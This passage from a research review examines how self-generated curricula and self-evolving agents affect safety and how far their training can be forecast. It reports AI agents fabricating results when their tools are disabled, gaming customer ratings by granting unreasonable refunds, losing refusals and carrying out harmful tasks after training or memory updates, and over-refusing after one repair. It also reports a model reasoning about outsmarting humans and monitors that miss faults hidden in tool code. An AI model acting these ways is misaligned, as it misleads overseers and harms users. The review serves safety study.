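Answering that question would require a control run with the same starting model, algorithm and number of steps, but with human-written problems. Shao and colleagues did not include one. The closest substitute is *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections to test models before and after reinforcement learning on existing mathematics and coding problems. On average, the share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning, but it rose by about 25 points in two models that had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning.

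Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards maintains safety. Their results for individual models are less reassuring. Weighting each collection by its size gives these rates of harmful replies:

| Starting model | Practice problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
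| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, with GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, with REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |

The average fell only because of the last two rows, where the starting model complied with most harmful prompts. The rate rose in the other four rows, by an average of 2.4 points, and the rise for the 32-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be due to chance.

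The first row is the most useful here, because Qwen2.5-7B is also the starting point of an Absolute Zero model. Its harmful replies rose by 2.6 points after practice on human-written mathematics and by 4.5 points on HarmBench after practice on its own puzzles. The two tests used different requests and prompt formats, and a gap of 2 points is well within the noise. Some of the decline in safety after self-play would therefore probably have occurred with human-written tasks too. It is still unknown whether self-generated tasks make it worse.

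Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little change. Let $s$ be the chance that a given line of response is safe and $g$ the chance that it succeeds. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the probability of each line of response by $w = e^{g/\beta}$ and rescales, which gives

$$|\text{change in safety}| \le \frac{|\text{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

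If safety and success are unrelated, their covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. If they are related, Cho and colleagues offer a second limit on the change in safety, the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence, another measure of the distance between two policies. This limit is weak. If training raises the pass rate from $p$ to 100% by removing the failures, the divergence is $1/p - 1$. At an initial pass rate of 50%, the limit is therefore 1, which would allow safety to fall from 100% to zero.

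The theory also treats each request separately, and its formula leaves out the weights that all requests share. The harmful requests in the tests never appear in training, so training can only affect the model's responses to them through those shared weights.

### A computer-use agent that stopped refusing

SEAgent, which learns unfamiliar desktop software with the help of a guidebook, also updates the model's weights. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer. Its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% before training to 55.3% afterward. In one case, the user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle people on social media. The original agent refused, but the trained one opened an image editor and began the task.

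Part of this increase may be due to skill, since SEAgent had become much better at using software and an agent that can finish more tasks can finish more harmful ones. But GPT-4o, which judged the agent's intentions, also found more unsafe ones in most categories, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

The results for single categories are less reliable because each category has only about 14 cases. Judging by the percentages, the number of scored cases also seems to have changed between the two tests. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for CAPTCHAs.

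### The "uh-oh moment"

Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) reports a different kind of warning sign, which appeared while training Llama-3.1-8B. In its reasoning, the model planned to design an absurdly convoluted function to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The paper calls this an "uh-oh moment" and concludes that such training may still need oversight.

The proposer is rewarded for puzzles that the solver often gets wrong, so talk of outsmarting machines partly restates its assignment. The remark about humans goes beyond that assignment. But one passage shows only that a model in this loop can produce such text. It doesn't show how often this happens, whether the untrained Llama model would write similar things given the same prompt, or whether the text is connected to harmful behavior. Counting such passages at successive checkpoints and in the untrained model would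 answer the first two questions. The safety tests by Shao and colleagues covered only the Qwen versions, so they can't answer the third.

### Agents that change only their memory

The declines so far followed changes to a model's weights. Agents can also learn without weight changes, by saving notes and reading them before later tasks, which lets researchers test much larger models.

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to the similarly named SEAgent. Running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, it worked through 50 software issues over three rounds and wrote down strategies. These notes raised the share of issues it resolved from 46% to 60%, but with the same notes in its prompt, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

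There is also a little evidence about honesty. Shao and colleagues disabled agents' tools and then gave them 30 tasks that required those tools. With a memory of past plans, Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 73.3% of the tasks, up from 63.3% without it, and GPT-4.1 in 70%, up from 60%, an increase of three tasks for each model.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave seven models notes from harmless tasks, either on WebArena's websites or in a simulated household, and then asked them to do harmful things in similar settings. In all 21 comparisons across three benchmarks, the agents carried out more harmful tasks after receiving the notes. Of 100 harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37 before and 50 after, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 to 23. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate on household hazards rose from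 24.5% to 36.4%.

Long prompts can make a model less careful, so the researchers replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 38 of the browser tasks with this padding, compared with 51 with notes it had built up as it worked. The padded prompt did less harm than the notes in all ten comparisons across five models, which is good evidence that the notes' content matters.

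Human annotators examined cases where the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one to find out what in the notes was responsible. Most often the notes supplied a procedure, such as opening something and placing an object inside, which the agent then followed when it should have refused. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, so some of the apparent safety before learning was due to formatting errors.

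In the runs where agents kept adding notes, the rate of harmful actions mostly rose early and then stayed high. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless web tasks, and its rate of harmful actions on an agent safety benchmark rose from about 52% to just over 55%, an increase of roughly 20 of the 657 tests. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues interpret this as steady, compounding erosion of safety. But the same model's rate rose by 2.4 points when it received a fixed set of notes all at once, so the evidence is stronger for a lasting shift than for a continuing decline in safety.

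### SEABench: rules that spread too far

An agent can also rewrite its own instructions or build new tools. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SEABENCH*, using a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In any one run, the assistant could change its operating instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills, but never its weights. It first worked on five ordinary tasks and updated itself in response to feedback. The researchers then stopped the updates and gave it five new tasks on which a careless habit could cause harm. For comparison, a copy that never updated itself did the same tasks.

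The self-updating assistants completed 47.2% of 720 final test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. They also behaved unsafely on 316 of those tasks. The unchanged copies never did, because the software repeatedly rewrote the tasks to find versions where only the updated assistant would fail.

A more informative count covers every task version the search tried. Updated assistants failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and unchanged ones in 833 (24.3%). On 514 task versions only the updated assistant failed, and on 242 only the unchanged one did. This difference is far too large to be chance, so ordinary updates can cause such failures. But the search was still steering toward tasks that the updated assistant would fail, so the figures probably overstate how often this would happen in normal use.

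Many failures began with a sensible adaptation to one task. Combining medical, insurance and calendar records helps an assistant prepare for a doctor's appointment, but an assistant that combines records for every task can send private details to an employer. One assistant built a tool that left sensitive information visible unless someone asked for redaction. Changes to tools and skills led to failures on 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory.

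### When the loop favors a faulty check

These agents all learned from harmless tasks. A curriculum could do more damage if it favored tasks whose checks reward the wrong behavior, and published systems have shown how that might start.

In search self-play, the proposer tended to write questions that made sense only alongside its own documents. The model that Liang and colleagues trained to vary problems began adding hints or answers to them. In both cases, the check no longer measured the intended skill.

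Solvers also find such gaps. In language self-play, for example, one solver answered most requests in Python code. A trick that works half the time has the same pass rate as a real skill that works half the time, so a filter on pass rates will keep the task.

The harm is easier to see in a case without a proposer, where only the agent's memory changed. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B, which stored its past actions and the customers' ratings. Its behavior was stable until about round 60, when unsafe responses suddenly became common. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and then began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. The rating served as the check, but it didn't account for what the refund cost the shop.

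These cases document separate parts of the process. None of them involves a proposer and a solver drifting together toward harmful actions.

### Repairs and their costs

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each kind of change:

| What had changed | Repair | Measure | Original | After the change | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B) | Training on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe replies | HarmBench safe rate | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
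| Memory (SE-Agent) | A prompt to treat memories as references only | RedCode-Gen refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | A safety instruction where the answers are combined | RedCode-Gen refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

(AFlow is software that searches for the best way to arrange several calls to a model. The arrangement it found for coding generated three answers and picked one, and it tended to pick the most detailed, which for a malicious request can be the most harmful.)

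The repair to the weights restored 13 of the 18 HarmBench refusals lost in training, though a change this small could be partly noise. It required extra computation and a dataset of human safety preferences, which gives up some of the independence from human data that motivated self-play. The memory prompt required almost no extra resources, and SE-Agent still resolved 60% of its software issues, but the prompt restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

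An instruction to assess safety first also helped agents that turn outside code into tools. With it, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% of software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, compared with 7.3% without it. All 371 projects were malicious, so the test did not measure how many safe projects the agent would also reject.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to an agent's memory. Notes about refusing such tasks largely stopped the rise in harmful behavior, even when the memory also contained examples of carrying them out. But GPT-4o then refused too much and completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks.

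Das and colleagues monitored the assistant's written reasoning without changing the assistant itself. Two small classifiers flag suspicious passages, and a separate commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, decides whether to block the output. On a test set of 192 outputs from the open model Kimi K2.5, the monitor blocked 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly blocked 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%).

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where harmful outputs are presumably much rarer. If 1% of outputs were harmful, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 14 false alarms for every harmful output it stopped. The monitor also needs access to the model's reasoning, which some companies hide. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% after changes to tools and skills, because the assistant's reasoning can be harmless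 when the fault is in the code of the tool it calls.

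## Can anyone foresee where such a curriculum will lead?

If developers could predict that practice on harmless coding puzzles would weaken a model's refusals, they could change the training before it did any damage. They might want to forecast the model's benchmark score, the tasks the curriculum will generate, or the final model's behavior, including dispositions such as a tendency to ask before deleting a file. Scores are the easiest of the three to forecast, at least when people choose the training tasks in advance.

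### Extrapolating a score

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of a training run and extended it to predict the rest:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 4,000 GPU-hours and $B$ at 2. The curve gives a pass rate of 0.36 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.45 after 4,000, 0.54 after 8,000 and 0.58 after 16,000.

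Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the later measurements. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. In three separate runs of the same recipe, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

These forecasts assume a fixed model and fixed training data, and they predict performance on problems from the same collection as the training problems. The recipe includes a simple curriculum that permanently drops any problem once the model's pass rate on it reaches 90%. The forecast therefore held even though the model affected which problems remained in a fixed pool. Khatri and colleagues left training on multi-turn and agent tasks to future work.

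Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested similar forecasts on other kinds of problems. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They compared the S-curve with a simpler formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps very well, so they extended training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the other leveled off as the S-curve predicts.

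The invented example above shows why early data may not reveal which formula is right. If each doubling of compute kept adding 0.09, as it did between 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate would reach 0.54 at 8,000, the same as the S-curve forecast. At 32,000, constant gains would give 0.72, while the S-curve would give 0.60. Forecasting the effect of doubling compute is therefore much safer than forecasting the effect of an eightfold increase.

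Cheng and colleagues forecast scores reliably for mathematics and for the average across benchmarks, but less reliably for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their scores on held-out training problems kept rising, so an accurate forecast of one score can be a poor guide to another. No one seems to have run a comparable test of extrapolation on a loop that writes its own tasks.

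### Why the tasks are harder to predict

The tasks in a self-generated curriculum depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the tasks it has already practiced, so an early difference can grow. Suppose a buffer starts with one algebra task and one geometry task. At each step, the proposer picks a task from the buffer at random and adds a new one of the same type. Probability theorists call this Pólya's urn. In this model, the long-run share of algebra is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0% to 100%, so knowing the starting buffer doesn't help predict it. The share becomes much easier to predict after the early steps. If the buffer is evenly split after 100 additions, there is a 95% chance that the final share will be within about 10 percentage points of 50%.

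Real curricula also contain pressures against divergence. When a solver has mastered algebra, a proposer rewarded for difficulty gets more reward for writing geometry problems, which could bring runs that started differently back together. The arithmetic alone is not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

Predicting the effect of a curriculum can require knowing what the model has already learned as well as what it will practice. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards but ended with different results. Random rewards are an unusual case, but the experiment isolates the learner's state as a cause.

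Some general tendencies are easier to foresee. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that a proposer tends to write clean, familiar tasks that resemble its pretraining data and to neglect rare patterns such as subtle metaphors. Training also favors whatever passes the admission filter. During training in *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which uses self-play for long tasks, the share of proposals that passed a rule-based filter rose from about 45% to 80%. The average task description grew from about 25 to 35 tokens, though longer descriptions are not necessarily better. One might have guessed both trends from the design, but it is much harder to predict from them what the tasks will teach.

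### Can a language model predict what practice will lead to?

The most direct evidence comes from *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026). They point out that a pass rate or a recent improvement describes only one task, while the value of practicing that task also depends on how practice changes performance on other tasks and what it allows the agent to learn later. Recent improvement also can't show whether a task the agent has never solved is worth practicing.

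Researchers tested whether a language model could supply the missing predictions in Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, using 256 goals such as placing a furnace. The agent in training was a network of about 6 million parameters, not a language model. Before training began, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash read descriptions of the game, the goals and the agent, but it never saw the agent's results. From these descriptions, it judged which goals would help with which others, and which skills would show that the agent was ready to practice a new goal.

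The researchers asked for the first set of judgments five times, with the goals in different orders. The weight $C(s,t)$ of a link from goal $s$ to goal $t$ is the share of the five answers that included it. The predicted benefit of practicing goal $m$ is then

$$D(m) = \sum_{t \ne m} w(t) \max_{p:\, m \to t}\ 0.3^{|p|} \prod_{(s,u)\in p} C(s,u)$$

where $w(t)$ is the importance of goal $t$ and $|p|$ is the number of links in a path $p$, which can be at most two. The sum leaves out goals that the agent already achieves reliably. If all five answers linked "have 32 wood" to the target "have 64 wood", that link would contribute 0.3. A path from 16 wood through 32 to 64 would contribute 0.09. The curriculum favors goals that have a high predicted benefit and on which the agent's success rate is currently changing.

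The table shows average success on four targets after about 1.5 billion game steps, over five training runs.

| Target | Recent progress only | With Gemini's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the Dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Have 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |
| Defeat a skeleton | Similar | 67%, reached sooner |

Agents that practiced only the target had no success on any of the four targets by the end. The comparison with recent progress somewhat favors the new method, because the older method had no way to prioritize useful goals other than the target. However, the older method still did not learn the wood or furnace target when half of the importance went to the other goals. The researchers also dropped two candidate targets on which no method had succeeded in a trial run, so these results may not be typical of hard goals.

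The benefit was smaller when the aim was to improve on all 256 goals, weighted equally. The predictions sped up early learning for an agent limited to the game's basic actions, but made little difference by the end. They raised average success from 25.5% to 31.3% for an agent that could use skills learned for other goals.

A better curriculum does not prove that the forecasts were accurate. When Pappalardo and colleagues randomly reassigned the goals in Gemini's network of predicted benefits, some of the improvement remained. In the successful runs, the shuffled network still happened to favor real prerequisites. The study measured how well agents learned but did not check each predicted link against what happened. The forecasts also covered only benefits, so they could not have warned of forgetting or a loss of caution.

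Early results could be misleading, too. On the Dungeon target, a version that used only direct links had a 12% success rate after a third of training, compared with 2% for the standard version. By the end, the rates were 16% and 44%. Yet when all goals counted equally, agents limited to basic actions learned to achieve largely the same goals with or without the predictions, with about 94% overlap. Different training paths can lead to similar abilities, at least when the list of goals is fixed.

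### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that makes "hard to foresee" more precise. An observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as tasks or successive versions of an agent, and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ from the first $t$ artifacts. The system is novel if an observer who stops learning at any time $t$ will always meet something less predictable further on:

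$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if a longer history always improves the prediction:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if that observer finds it both novel and learnable. Suppose a developer predicts the type of each later task after phase 2, and is wrong about 10% of the tasks in phase 3 and 60% of those in phase 10. A new forecast made after phase 9 is wrong about only 15% of the tasks in phase 10. If this pattern continued, the curriculum would be open-ended for the developer, who could not plan the whole run in advance but could improve the forecast by updating it at every phase.

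Many self-generated curricula would not meet this definition. If a proposer keeps rewording the same questions, they stop being novel once the observer has learned the pattern. A proposer that switches at random between unrelated topics might stay surprising, but its history would not help anyone predict the next topic.

Because no observer can watch forever, Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness over a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with an automatic curriculum drawn from 25 billion task variants. After about a month of training, its gains in new abilities began to level off. They attribute this to limits in the tasks and in the size of the agent's network.

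An open-ended system can still be predictable in practice. The definition requires prediction errors to keep rising, but the increases can be tiny. Predictability also depends on what the observer measures. A curriculum may be entirely predictable to someone who tracks only the average pass rate, but not to someone trying to predict the tasks. Hughes and colleagues still see a problem for human control, because open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design" and often have no clear objective that a designer could adjust.

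### Same recipe, different random seeds

One way to measure predictability is to repeat a run with a different random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. No published study appears to have compared the tasks that a self-generated curriculum produces under different seeds. *CompassPlay* ran its coding self-play with three seeds, but it compares accuracy rather than tasks. The available evidence comes from other kinds of training.

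Scores can be quite reproducible. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models on coding problems with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of the final scores was at most about 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Two versions of the larger model, trained with different sets of tests, scored almost the same, at 61.7% and 61.6%, but one consistently wrote more programs that exceeded their time or memory limits, a difference that was not visible in the scores.

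Results vary more between runs in other training setups. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents try to improve small language models across several subjects. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation over three seeds was mostly between 1 and 3 points, but it reached 5.6 in mathematics and 6.9 in code. In the Craftax study, success on the Dungeon target averaged 44% with a standard deviation of 27 points, so the average is a poor predictor of any single run.

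A model's behavior can be stable across training runs in one respect and erratic in another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, with different seeds. All three versions reasoned entirely in Greek, and their average reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of responses that never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or recipe.

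*Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a model's decisions depended on its written reasoning. In three runs that rewarded accuracy, the measure was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant on its own, so someone who ran only one seed could have drawn a confident conclusion in either direction.

Training can still have consistent effects on dispositions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested models for misaligned behavior after they had learned to exploit flaws in their reward. With four or five runs per condition, every run in some conditions scored higher than every run in others, which is the largest difference the statistical test could detect. The analysis treats each training run as one data point, because testing a single model on thousands of questions would measure that model well but give very little evidence about what the next run would produce.

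*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) uses KL divergence to compare models from separate pretraining runs. Late in training, larger models became more alike again, while smaller ones did not. This might mean that larger models are more predictable, but models in ordinary pretraining do not choose their own data.

### From the starting model to a distant successor

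Some safety researchers argue that tests before a model's release may become less informative if the model keeps learning afterward, especially if nothing limits its total change. Testing a model before it trains on a self-generated curriculum has a similar weakness. Developers can consider side effects when they choose ordinary training tasks, but a self-generating loop selects tasks for difficulty or reward. Small changes in each phase can add up, and safety behavior declined in several systems, as earlier sections described.

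Even a fixed training set can make an uncommon strategy dominant. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen before and after mathematics training, with each model answering 240 questions 16 times. In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used a strategy that the original model never used on the same question. On one programming question, the original model compared pairs directly all 16 times, while the trained model used binary search 11 times. The original model may still have been able to use binary search, since a strategy it chooses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. Whether training created the strategy or only made it common, a small test beforehand would probably have missed it.

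The same mathematics data also had opposite effects on Qwen and another model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, in many tasks outside mathematics. Qwen was a base model and Gemma was already instruction-tuned, so the model family may not be the only reason for the difference.

Cheng and colleagues explain such differences with a simplified model of training, in which the probability of strategy $z$ on a new problem $x'$ becomes

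$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}$$

where the $x_i$ are the training problems and $c$ measures how similar the new problem is to each one. If a strategy became twice as likely on each of four training problems, each with a similarity of 0.5, its weight on the new problem would rise fourfold before rescaling. This helps if the new problem needs that strategy and hurts if it needs a different one. A forecast therefore requires the training problems, the similarities and the strategies that the new problem needs. In a self-generated curriculum, the later training problems don't exist yet.

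Developers can inspect generated tasks before training because the tasks are usually readable text or code. Reading them is a good way to find requests for harmful actions or checks that reward the wrong result. It is less useful for predicting side effects, since the puzzles that weakened refusals in the Coder model looked harmless. A random sample of 100 tasks also has a 37% chance of missing a given type that makes up 1% of the total.

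Developers can also test each checkpoint and go back to an earlier one if something has gone wrong. They may then not need a long-range forecast, provided the tests detect the problem and the agent cannot do serious damage during the training phase.

Many training loops plateau early, which limits how far some of them go. R-Zero's score, for example, peaked after a few rounds. But a flat score is weak evidence that the model's other behavior has stopped changing, and a method that avoids the plateau also removes this limit.

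### What to record at each phase

Most useful forecasts would cover the next phase, with an update once its results are in. The table lists measurements developers could make and the prediction each would support.

| Record at each phase | What it helps predict | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on a fixed set of unseen tasks | The score after about twice the compute | Other skills, or a sudden change in the generated tasks |
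| Solve rates of new tasks and reasons for rejection | Whether the next phase will have enough useful tasks | What those tasks teach |
| Types of task, grouped by skill | The mix of tasks in the next phase | Rare or entirely new types |
| Training reward compared with independently checked accuracy | An approaching collapse | Errors that the independent check shares |
| KL divergence from the original model on a fixed set of requests | How much room the set limits leave for further change | Changes on other requests |
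| Tests of refusals, honesty and asking permission | The short-term direction of those habits | Situations outside the tests |
| Short extra runs from the same checkpoint with new seeds | How much the next phase could vary | Uncommon outcomes |

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports combined solve rates for problems generated over 15 rounds. The solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the problems, had mixed results on 32.3%, and always solved the remaining 12%. These totals describe the difficulty of the whole curriculum, but predicting where it will lead would require knowing whether the unsolved share was rising or falling. Records should therefore report each phase separately.

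A limit on KL divergence can turn a safety test into a rough forecast. If an agent makes no improper deletions in 1,000 independent trials, its true rate of improper deletion is probably below 0.3%. If the next training phase can change the policy by a KL divergence of at most 0.02 on the same kinds of requests, that rate could rise to at most about 2%. After ten such phases, with each change measured from the previous policy, the upper bound on the rate grows to roughly 70%, which is too loose to be useful.

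The most direct way to measure how predictable the next phase is would be to run it several times from the same checkpoint. In a ten-phase curriculum, each repeat adds about 10% to the training compute. Developers could compare the new tasks and the resulting behavior as well as the scores. A few repeats would still miss some problems. If one run in five went badly, five repeats would all look fine about a third of the time.
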